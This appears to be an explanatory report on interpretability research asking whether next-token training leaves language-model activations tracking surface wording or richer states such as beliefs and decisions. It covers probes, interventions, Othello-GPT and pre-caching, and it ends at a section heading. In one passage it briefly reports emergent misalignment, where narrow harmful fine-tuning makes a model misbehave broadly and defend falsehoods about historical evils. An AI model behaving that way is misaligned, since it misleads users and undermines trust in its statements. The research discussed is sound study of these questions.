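# Does next-token training make a language model's internal states track surface syntax rather than beliefs or decisions?

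## What does it mean for an internal state to track syntax, a belief or a decision?

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that assign probabilities to text. Developers first pre-train the network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, then post-train it with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to act as an assistant. Researchers can record every number the network computes, and those who work in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers represent. Some researchers report internal states that resemble beliefs, plans or decisions. Others object that predicting the next word doesn't require any of these, and that the network's internal states therefore track wording and grammar.

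Who is right depends partly on experiments and partly on what one means by "track" and by "belief". Both words cover several different things.

### Tokens, layers and directions

A model reads and writes text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the notation of Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn's *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), it learns the distribution $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1 \cdots x_t)$. The next-token loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

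$$L_t = -\ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1 \cdots x_t)$$

Suppose the training text is "The Sun circles the Earth" and the model has read the first four words. If it gives "Earth" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. Training then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to raise that probability, and at 0.5 the loss would be 0.69. The loss formula does not take into account whether the sentence is true.

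Between input and prediction the text passes through a stack of layers. At each token position the network keeps one long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

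The attention part brings in information from earlier positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) part works on each position separately. Each hidden unit of an MLP, called a neuron, computes a single number from the stream, then adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the stream. An activation is any of these numbers, or a list of them, at one layer and position for a given input.

According to Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the residual stream at each position starts out holding little more than which token is there, and at the last layer a single matrix multiplication turns it into scores for the next token. The dispute is mostly about what the stream holds in the layers between.

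Many single neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so it is hard to tell from them what an internal state tracks. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties that correspond to a direction in activation space. If $w$ is the direction and $h$ the activation, the dot product $w \cdot h$ gives the strength of the feature. Rofin and colleagues count any direction as a feature. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the activation along the direction changes the model's behaviour in the matching way. The stricter definition suits this question better, because the looser one includes directions that the rest of the network doesn't use.

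Two tools do most of the work. A probe is a small classifier. A researcher runs labelled texts through the model, collects the activations, trains the probe to predict the labels from them, and tests it on new texts. An intervention changes an activation on purpose to see whether the output changes as predicted. The researcher may add a direction, copy in an activation from a run on another text (activation patching), or delete everything that lies along a probe's direction $w$:

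$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

### One false sentence at five levels

In an imagined historical story, an ancient astronomer tells a pupil, "The Sun circles the Earth." The astronomer means it, but it is false. It helps that the sentence is about the real Sun, because *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classes statements about fictional entities as neither true nor false, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) puts "Peter Pan can fly" in a separate category from empirical truth. A model's activation at a token in the astronomer's sentence might carry five different things.

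The simplest property an internal state can track is token identity. A probe at the position of "Sun" recovers that the token is "Sun", and its output changes if the story has "our star" there instead.

Syntax here includes grammar and format. For example, "Sun" is singular, so its verb takes an "s", and an open quotation mark needs closing. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the natural test, which is to edit the activation and see whether the prediction changes. A model will probably predict "are" over "is" after "People", and editing the activation from plural to singular should make "is" more likely. Editing "Sun" from singular to plural should likewise favour "circle" over "circles". A probe without an edit is weaker evidence. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may succeed because the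 activation encodes which word is present, and the word is usually enough to identify its category. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. A score of 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones would be very weak evidence that the activation encodes grammatical category.

A state that tracks the meaning of "The Sun circles the Earth" should change when the two nouns are swapped, because "The Earth circles the Sun" makes the opposite claim with the same tokens and grammar. The state should persist when the sentence is paraphrased as "our planet has the Sun going round it". *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applies a version of this test to statements about cause and effect. Its test for "encodes" requires that a linear readout recover the right direction of causation and reverse on a minimal pair with that direction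 reversed, and that control directions do no better than chance on either.

A well-known case at this level is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review the evidence in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The feature responds to mentions of the bridge in different languages and to pictures of it, and it reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. No pattern of English wording could explain the response to pictures. But a belief requires representing a claim about the bridge, which is a good deal more than registering that a text concerns it.

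To believe a claim is to accept it as true as well as to represent its meaning. Someone can assert, deny or joke about the claim that the Sun circles the Earth, and a state that represents only the claim is the same in all three cases. To find a belief, researchers have to show that some state differs between accepted and rejected claims, and specify who accepts or rejects them.

A decision is a state that fixes a later answer or action before the model writes it. Suppose the prompt goes on, "Was the astronomer right? Answer in one word:". If an activation already fixes the answer as "No", altering that activation should change the answer to "Yes". Anthropic's paper reports a similar experiment with the J-lens, its method for reading an activation as the words it makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. At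 the colon before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the Soccer direction for the Rugby direction at every token position and left the rest of the activations alone, the model answered "Rugby". This is good evidence that the state controls the answer, but weaker evidence that the model chose the sport earlier, because the model must already predict the answer at the colon, and a swap at every position can't show when the model chose.

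### Three things people call a belief

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use "belief" to mean a probability distribution over the hidden states of whatever produces the text. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on the output of simple machines that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. The best possible predictor updates this distribution after each token, and the researchers could recover the distribution from the residual stream with a linear map. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar finding for a pre-trained language model, where patching the state also steered the output.

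In the astronomer example, the hidden state might be the kind of document. If a novel and a textbook's list of old errors were equally likely beforehand, and the words "told the pupil" are nine times as common in novels as in such lists, the estimated probability of a novel should rise to 90% after those words. This latent-state belief is very useful for predicting what comes next, but it isn't a belief about the Sun.

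A model may also represent what someone believes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. In one story the right answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The researchers then replaced the activation at the final token with the one from another story, where the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they did this at layers beyond 56, the model answered "tea". At layers 34 to 52 it answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the correct answer in neither. The middle layers evidently held a pointer to the first drink mentioned, not yet the drink's name. Order of mention is surface information, so the model tracks a character's belief partly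 by using surface information.

The remaining sense, and the one people usually care about, is the model's own acceptance of a proposition. This report uses "model belief" to mean an internal state that represents a proposition as true and guides what the model says and does across contexts. Herrmann and Levinstein would require accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects and actual use by the model before calling a state belief-like.

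In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model that speaks as Aristotle or Darwin also accepts what they accepted. Their truth probes scored statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers made it adopt the persona almost perfectly, but the probe score for the era's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, and the model defended such claims in only 14.2% of cases when challenged. More thorough character training raised the probe score by 0.124 and the defence rate to 62.3%. For comparison, they tested emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful fine-tuning makes a model misbehave broadly. This fine-tuning raised the score for falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28, and the defence rate across all the claims tested was 56%.

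So the two measures rank the methods differently, since the more stubborn model had the smaller internal shift. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may track something related to belief, such as how coherent or likely a statement is.

In the astronomer's story, a capable model could assign 90% probability to "novel" as the next word while representing the astronomer as convinced and the sentence as false. A probe labelled "belief" might respond to any of these three, or to the quotation marks in the text.

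### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The claim that next-token training makes internal states track surface syntax has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, activations carry only surface information: which tokens occur, in what order, and in what grammatical or formatting pattern. Beckmann and Queloz, who reject this form, describe a similar view, in which a language model is a hugely enlarged table of counts that records, for example, how often "dog" and how often "cat" follows "The best pet is a". In the weak form, activations carry other information too, but surface information dominates, so attempts to read beliefs from them are unreliable because they often pick up the wording instead. Both forms start from the training objective, but they need different tests.

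One solid counterexample would refute the strong form, and the bridge feature, which also responds to pictures, already casts doubt on it. That would still leave the weak form open, because it is a claim about proportions and may hold for one layer or probe but fail for another.

### Why a readable state may go unused

Even if a probe recovers the right property without confusing it with wording, it doesn't show whether the model uses that property. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes available information from used information. If $V$ is the correct value, $H$ the internal state and $Y$ the model's answer, the available information is $I(V;H)$ and the used information is $I(V;Y)$. The used information can't exceed the available information because the answer depends on the state.

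A model's answer can use none of the information available in its internal state. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. Let $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let the internal state equal $Z$, and let the model's scores for its two possible answers be $0$ and $Z-2$. The second score is then $-2$ or $-1$, so anyone who sees it can recover the full bit of information in $Z$. But both values are below $0$, so the model always picks the first answer.

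Trained networks can also contain information that their outputs don't reflect. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examined Pythia-6.9B, an open model, at checkpoints from its training. Early on, a probe could detect from the activations whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural before the model's output reflected it. This happened because the probe and the model's output matrix read the same activation along different directions, and the information reaches the output only once those directions align.

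In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) directly tested whether a model uses the information that probes can decode from it. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where predicting a closing bracket requires finding the most recent unmatched opener. Probes could recover the nesting depth at each point, but deleting the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from the closing position to the matching opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link.

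Further interventions inside the attention mechanism indicated that the same directions help determine where attention goes, so this is not quite a clean case of information that the network carries but doesn't use. The network may have already used depth before the point where the researchers deleted it, and their probe may have found a leftover there.

Deletion can also fail to reveal that a model uses some information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the residual stream as redundant compared with the model's output, and Barez and colleagues warn that if a second copy of the information survives, behaviour may stay the same even though the model normally relies on the deleted copy. Unchanged behaviour is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information than changed behaviour is that it does. Even changed behaviour counts as evidence only if the deletion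 left everything else intact.

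## Why would next-token training be expected to leave only surface patterns?

The strong form of the claim, that activations carry only surface information, owes more to reasoning about training than to measurements of activations. Written out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The loss depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to tokens.
2. Training keeps only those internal states that lower the loss.
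3. Surface patterns, such as which words usually follow which, lower the loss most cheaply.
4. So the internal states of a trained model track surface patterns.

The loss measures only how well a model predicts tokens, and surface patterns are easy to learn. But a model that has learned which words follow which still makes plenty of errors, and something other than a surface pattern might reduce them. Training would leave only surface patterns only if learning stopped there, or if nothing else could reduce the remaining errors. Most of the evidence is about whether either condition holds.

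### Does a loss on tokens ignore meaning?

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text has no causal contact with the things that words refer to, and so can't intend to refer to them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that a word means something on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions and beliefs, and that language models can't have these even implicitly.

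One of their reasons is that tokenising discards meaning. The word "bat" gets the same numerical code whether the text is about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. Another is that the model is only ever trained to predict tokens. They conclude that if a model has any implicit beliefs, these are "beliefs about the statistical correlations between tokens". They say that a New Yorker asked the way from Jackson Heights to NYU remembers facts about the subway, whereas a model retrieves only which tokens tend to occur together.

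The point about "bat" is correct for the vector that enters the first layer, but not for later layers. By then attention has brought in information from the earlier text, so the activation at "bat" can differ between "The cricketer dropped the bat" and "The cave sheltered a bat". We would have to measure the activations to find out whether they differ in a way that tracks the meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer the beliefs about correlations from the training task, but that inference is what is in dispute. They also point to the randomness with which a chatbot picks its next token, but the random draw happens after the network has computed its probabilities, so it is weak evidence about the activations behind them.

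A more technical complaint is that the loss punishes correct synonyms. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, give the example of a model that predicts "mom" where the text has "mother". Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, propose a loss that accepts any suitable word. If $S$ is the preceding text and $T^*$ is the set of words that would express the same thing there, their concept loss is

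$$L_{\text{concept}} = -\ln \sum_{t \in T^*} p(t \mid S)$$

Suppose the text is "this sticker can be placed here". The model gives "placed" a probability of 0.3, and gives "placed", "attached", "put" and the other synonyms 0.8 between them. The next-token loss is 1.20, while the concept loss is only 0.22. That looks like a heavy penalty for a model that got the meaning right. But the probability of "placed" is the probability of the whole set times the share that "placed" has within it, so the ordinary loss splits exactly into two parts:

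$$-\ln p(\text{placed} \mid S) = \underbrace{-\ln P(T^* \mid S)}_{0.22} \; \underbrace{-\ln p(\text{placed} \mid T^*, S)}_{0.98}$$

The next-token loss is therefore the entire concept loss plus a loss for the choice of word. Averaged over many texts, it doesn't favour a single wording, because it is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each synonym occurs. This counts against the strong form, since predicting the right meaning always lowers the loss. It fits the weak form better, because most of the loss in this example comes from wording, and a network of limited size has to use some of its capacity to predict wording.

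Training on concepts changes a model's internal states. Zhang and colleagues further trained nine open models, of one to eight billion parameters, with the concept loss. Afterward, the similarity between a model's final-layer activations for two sentences matched human judgments of similarity better than it did after the same training with the next-token loss. Training with sets of random words instead of synonyms didn't produce the same gain. The models also did better on factual and scientific questions, but not on commonsense ones. Their perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average next-token loss, was one to two points worse than after further training with the next-token loss.

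Next-token training had probably left out less than the complaint suggests. The synonyms came from the models' own top 100 predictions, and applying the concept loss to a single word per text worked about as well as applying it to every noun, verb and adjective. Such a quick adjustment seems more like rearranging what the models had already learned than teaching them meanings. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the middle layers, where they note that larger models may represent meaning more strongly.

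Iyer and colleagues' results on Llama-3-8B are weaker than they imply in their summary. Their variant with the lowest perplexity kept the ordinary loss and changed only the data, adding copies of sentences with the nouns replaced by broader terms, such as "dessert" for "cake". Changing the loss to reward broader terms gave perplexities of 228 and 244 on the combined data, compared with 63 for the next-token baseline. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a next-token baseline scored highest, at 0.872, and the best concept-trained model scored 0.855.

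### A shortcut through a graph

The best evidence that cheap patterns can crowd out better ones comes from a puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, gave models a graph in which several paths leave one starting node, and asked for the path that ends at a given goal. For example, suppose the start is 5 and there are two paths, 5→8→3→9 and 5→2→7→4. The model reads the connections in random order:

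3–9, 5–2, 8–3, 7–4, 5–8, 2–7

It then reads the start, 5, and the goal, 4. The correct answer is 5, 2, 7, 4.

During training, the model predicts each token of the answer given the correct earlier tokens. To predict 7 after 2, it can find the connection that begins with 2 and copy the number at the other end. It can predict 4 after 7 the same way. This method uses only the identity and order of tokens, which are surface information in the strictest sense. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

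The trick fails at the first step because both 5–8 and 5–2 begin with 5. The model has to work back from the goal, from 4 to 7 and from 7 to 2. If it splits its probability evenly between 8 and 2, its loss is $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) at that step and close to zero everywhere else.

The remaining loss does not reward partial progress towards the real solution. Predicting the later tokens could have taught the model the individual steps of the backward search, but the shortcut already predicts them perfectly. Only the first step is left to learn, and to get it right the model has to find every link of the search at once. If each of the $l$ links has $|C|$ candidate operations, only one of the $|C|^l$ combinations works. With ten candidates and five links, that is one in 100,000.

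Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba models, which have a different architecture, on up to 200,000 of these puzzles until they fit the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, with $d$ paths, the models found the right path about $1/d$ of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The same kinds of network learned the task when the researchers reversed the answer so that it started from the goal, so the failure wasn't due to a limit on what the networks could compute.

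A small change to the objective can also fix this failure. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that on two-path graphs next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. Training the model to predict one additional token ahead raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. On 3-SAT, a logic task in which the model must find true or false values for variables that satisfy every clause of a formula, next-token training reached 10.4% and predicting seven tokens ahead reached 87.5%. The training objective can therefore greatly affect what a network learns, so we can infer something about the inside of a model from it.

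It is much less clear whether ordinary text works like these graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but don't test, that something similar happens with stories, where a model learns to predict a resolution from the backstory it has just read and never learns to plan the backstory before writing the conflict. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, calls the extension to more complex planning "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". He made the graph task learnable with otherwise standard next-token training by hiding some of the answer tokens in the input. To predict 7 without seeing 2, a model must learn part of the backward search, which then helps it predict the first step. But his fixes stopped working well as the graphs grew.

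Huang and colleagues also tried graphs in which every node along the path branches, so that copying the next connection no longer works. Next-token training began to succeed on these graphs, and it improved with more data and larger models. Models seem to rely on the shortcut when it predicts nearly every token and the rest of the task can't be learned in pieces. Predicting text written by people can probably be learned more gradually. Each bit of astronomy a model learns, for example, will help it predict a few more words of an astronomy textbook.

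### Training can leave more than the loss requires

Even if training keeps only what lowers the loss, it can keep more than surface patterns. A representation of a fact lowers the loss whenever the fact helps prediction. The fact doesn't have to help predict the very next token, because the loss on later tokens also adjusts what the network computes at earlier positions.

Training can even produce structure that prediction doesn't need. Nagarajan returned to the path-finding task in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), this time with one fixed graph that wasn't in the prompt. The researchers trained the model on pairs of neighbouring nodes, so that it had to store the graph in its parameters, and on the first step of 75% of the paths. On the remaining paths, next-token models predicted the first step with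 up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes.

The models learned similar vectors for nodes on the same path, although a table of neighbours would have been enough to fit the pairs. Given the far end of a path, a model can then find the first step with one comparison, where a table would need a long chain of lookups. This arrangement appeared even when the researchers trained on neighbouring pairs alone, so no example had linked the two ends of a path. In one small graph, a lookup table formed after two training steps and was replaced by this arrangement after about a hundred.

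Nobody fully knows why this happens, as the paper's title states. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the effect in a simpler network to a bias in how training proceeds, but leave the question open for transformers. The effect resembles grokking, in which a network that has long done little except memorise its training data abruptly starts to handle new data, typically while its internal complexity falls. Beckmann and Queloz cite grokking against the surface view. These results come from small networks on artificial tasks, so they can't show how often this happens in a chatbot. They do show that the solution a network ends up with isn't always the one that was easiest to learn.

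### An objective and the mechanism that meets it

The general reply to this argument is that an objective doesn't determine the mechanism that meets it. Scott Alexander gives an accessible version in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He says the argument rests on a confusion between levels of optimisation. Evolution selected human genes for survival and reproduction, and it produced brains that learn largely by predicting what their senses will receive next. But someone doing a maths problem thinks about steps such as carrying the one, not about reproduction or sensory prediction. Alexander compares the company that trains an AI to evolution, and next-token prediction to sensory prediction. Whatever procedures the network has learned are a further level, like the steps in the maths problem.

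*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) likewise grants that the objective is token prediction but argues, drawing on how biologists explain organisms, that this objective can't fully explain what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accept that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth. They ask whether a model comes to represent the world as a means to better prediction.

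The analogy with evolution shows, by counterexample, that we can't infer the content of a mind from the process that shaped it. But it gives no reason to think that a particular network has beliefs, since selection for reproduction produced bacteria as well as mathematicians.

### Counting characters to end a line

Alexander's main example from inside a language model is an Anthropic study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. A line break is a token, so predicting one is literally next-token prediction. Because line breaks are pure formatting, this task should be among the most likely to need only frequency statistics.

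In a text wrapped at 50 characters, the current line might read "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the next token should be a line break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it brings the line to only 46. A person can see where the line ends, but the model receives only token codes, which don't show how long the words are.

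Gurnee and colleagues found that the model works out how much room is left on a line in stages. Early layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, and at each earlier line break the model represents how long that line was. Attention then compares the current count with the earlier line lengths. The counts lie along a twisting curve that takes up about six dimensions of activation space. Some attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) rotate this curve so that a count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A head responds strongly when the count and width line up, which happens near the end of the line. Together, several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate of how many characters remain.

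Late in the network, the model combines this estimate with the length of the word it is about to predict. It represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a random line-break position above a random other position 91% of the time.

Interventions support the account. Deleting the character count from an early layer had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count at the end of the "aluminum" line with the typical activation for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

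The model computes quantities that its input doesn't state and compares them, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of a language model as a huge table of word frequencies. Even so, most of these states track surface information, because a character count is a formatting property. The exception is information about the next word. The two prompts differ only in whether the number is 13 or 50, and the right place for the line break depends on which element has that atomic number, so placing it correctly requires some knowledge of chemistry.

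### Possible states and readable ones

Next-token training can therefore produce states richer than surface patterns, so we can't infer surface-level states from a token-level loss. This defeats the main argument for the strong form, but it doesn't establish which richer states a given model has or whether accurate prediction requires them. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires, because that would also require stable dispositions to act.

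Such states are even harder to read, because a probe for the state of a game may only be picking up the moves, just as a probe for grammatical category may only be picking up the word. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe that learned the rules of the game could compute the board from activations that recorded only the moves.

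Gurnee and colleagues ran into a related problem when studying how a model tracks character counts. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, even though the model doesn't store the count along a single line. The researchers had also begun by probing and patching without a map of the model's features, and made little progress. In hindsight, they write, they had trained probes for different quantities from the ones the model represents cleanly. They could check their guesses against the true number of characters, but nobody has a comparable way to check guesses about what a model believes.

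## Which internal features does the next-token loss reward?

The loss on later tokens also adjusts what a network computes at earlier positions, so training might produce a feature at one position because it helps with prediction at a later one. Rofin and colleagues trace features to their origins by following the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter and sets the direction of every training step.

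Many trained networks contain features that aren't needed to predict the next token perfectly. We wouldn't expect this if the loss rewarded only what helps with the very next token.

### Three routes from the loss to an activation

The total loss is the sum of the losses $L_j$ at all positions $j$. It can shape the residual stream $r$ at layer $k$ and position $i$ in three ways: direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing.

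In direct learning, the signal comes from $L_i$, the loss on the next token, and reaches the parameters through $r$. In pre-caching, the signal also passes through $r$, but it comes from the loss on a later token, which depends on $r$ through attention at a later position. Circuit sharing covers every path that bypasses $r$. Those paths still matter because a transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so it tends to compute at $i$ what it learns to compute elsewhere.

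To separate the routes, Rofin and colleagues calculate each gradient a second time while treating $r$ as a constant, so that no signal passes through it. If $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ (for "stop-gradient") is the loss calculated in this way, the three components are:

$$\nabla L_{\text{direct}} = \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}$$

$$\nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} = \sum_{j>i} \left( \nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}} \right)$$

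$$\nabla L_{\text{shared}} = \sum_{j} \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}$$

The second sum leaves out earlier positions because they can't read $r$. Added together, the components equal the gradient of the total loss exactly.

### An XOR computed too early

Suppose every training text is four bits long. The first three bits, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, are independent fair coin flips. The fourth is $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, which is 1 if the first two bits differ and 0 if they match. A model predicts each bit after the first from the bits before it. Earlier bits don't help predict $x_2$ or $x_3$, so the average loss on each is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the model doesn't compute the XOR, the same minimum applies to $x_4$, and the total is at least 2.08. Computing the XOR lowers that minimum to 1.39.

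At position 2 the model has seen both bits it needs to compute the XOR, but its task there is to predict $x_3$. The XOR doesn't help with that, since the best prediction is 50:50 whatever its value, so direct learning gives no reason to compute it at that position.

Pre-caching does give a reason. In a network with two layers, position 2 can compute the XOR in the first layer, and position 3 can copy it through attention in the second. The loss on $x_4$ then depends on how well position 2 did its job, so the gradient of that loss flows back through the attention link and improves the computation. (A one-layer network can't do this, because its only attention step comes before position 2 has combined the bits.)

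The XOR can also appear at position 2 through circuit sharing. The model might compute the XOR entirely at position 3, by attending to positions 1 and 2 and combining the two bits in the MLP. The same parameters run at position 2, where both bits are also available, so they may compute the XOR there too, even though no later position uses it.

A probe at position 2 would find the XOR whether the model pre-cached it to predict $x_4$ or computed it only as a by-product of shared parameters. Deleting it would ruin the prediction in the first case and change nothing in the second. So a network can contain readable but unused information simply because it reuses its parameters.

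### Trained for the next token or for later ones?

People who write about AI online disagree about how to describe next-token training. One side holds that a pre-trained model learns only to predict the next token, and that any preparation for later tokens is just a means to that end, because every gradient starts from a next-token loss. The other side holds that an activation in a middle layer serves any later token it can help predict. For example, a name may come up again pages later, so it helps to store the name in a form that later positions can use, whatever the next word is. On this view, only a small part of the network learns exclusively from the next token.

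Every term in the decomposition begins at some next-token loss, but in a text of 64 tokens, an activation at position 10 can affect the loss at that position and at 53 later ones. Only the last layer's output is restricted to affecting the loss on the immediate next token, because no later layer takes it as input.

Counting the terms doesn't tell us how large they are, though. Even the second side expects some bias towards the next token, because position $i$ has access to more of the text than earlier positions, and later positions come too late to predict token $i+1$. We need experiments to find out whether most of the training signal concerns later tokens.

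### Two counting tasks

Rofin and colleagues tested the account by removing the pre-caching and circuit-sharing routes. They removed pre-caching with myopic training, a method from Wu, Morris and Levine's *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024) that stops the gradient from the loss at one position from reaching the activations at others. They removed circuit sharing by giving the network separate parameters for early and late positions.

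They trained two-layer transformers on strings whose first ten tokens are random, for example:

B A C B A C A B A C

In the Majority task, the next ten tokens repeat whichever token was most frequent, here A. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat whichever token most often followed an A, here C. If tokens tie, these ten tokens are drawn at random from the tied ones. During the first ten tokens, knowing which token is ahead so far, or whether the previous token was an A, doesn't help predict the next one.

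Probes recovered these features least reliably in networks that had neither pre-caching nor circuit sharing, and restoring either one helped. The networks' accuracy on the first predictable token was as follows:

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Separate parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic, separate parameters | 0.96 | 0.76 |

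Majority needs only one attention step, which can count the tokens when the answer is due. Conditioned Majority needs two. First, each position has to store whether the token before it was an A, and then a later position has to look up the positions where it was. Storing this information never helps at the position that stores it, so training does not reward a myopic network for learning to do so.

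They also measured how much each route contributed in an ordinary training run. They trained a network, fitted a probe with direction $w$ to the finished version, and then repeated the training exactly, with the same starting parameters and the same order of data. At each step they computed the mismatch between the feature as it stood and its final form:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( w \cdot r_{\text{now}} - w \cdot r_{\text{final}} \right)^2$$

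A component's influence is how much its share of each training step reduces this mismatch, summed over the whole run. In the Majority task, circuit sharing accounted for most of the feature during the random tokens. Direct learning accounted for most of it from the tenth token, where the feature first helps with the immediate prediction. The ordinary networks trained on Conditioned Majority showed no clear pattern, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that these networks had learned a less robust shortcut.

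### What Othello-GPT knows about the board

Othello is a good test because the tokens record the moves but not the resulting board. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares where players put their discs, such as "E6", and not the discs' current colours.

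In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the original Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. It can't have memorised the games, because a version trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02% when tested on all four.

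The 1.7% error rate came from their nonlinear probes. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% of squares when applied to an untrained network, which also retains some information about the moves. This difference weakens the objection that the probe computes the board from the moves, but doesn't rule it out, because training might make the moves easier to read.

The interventions are more convincing. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A table of how often one move follows another would have no entries for these boards.

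Earlier linear probes never got below 20% error. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that those probes had used the wrong labels. The network stores each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black and white. This coding suits the task because one rule for finding legal moves then works on every turn. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc by adding a single vector at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

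They also found that the board explains only part of the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the full board, and this became more common as the board filled up. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough to predict them. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions at that stage, which suggests that it uses several methods at once.

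### A fragile picture of the board

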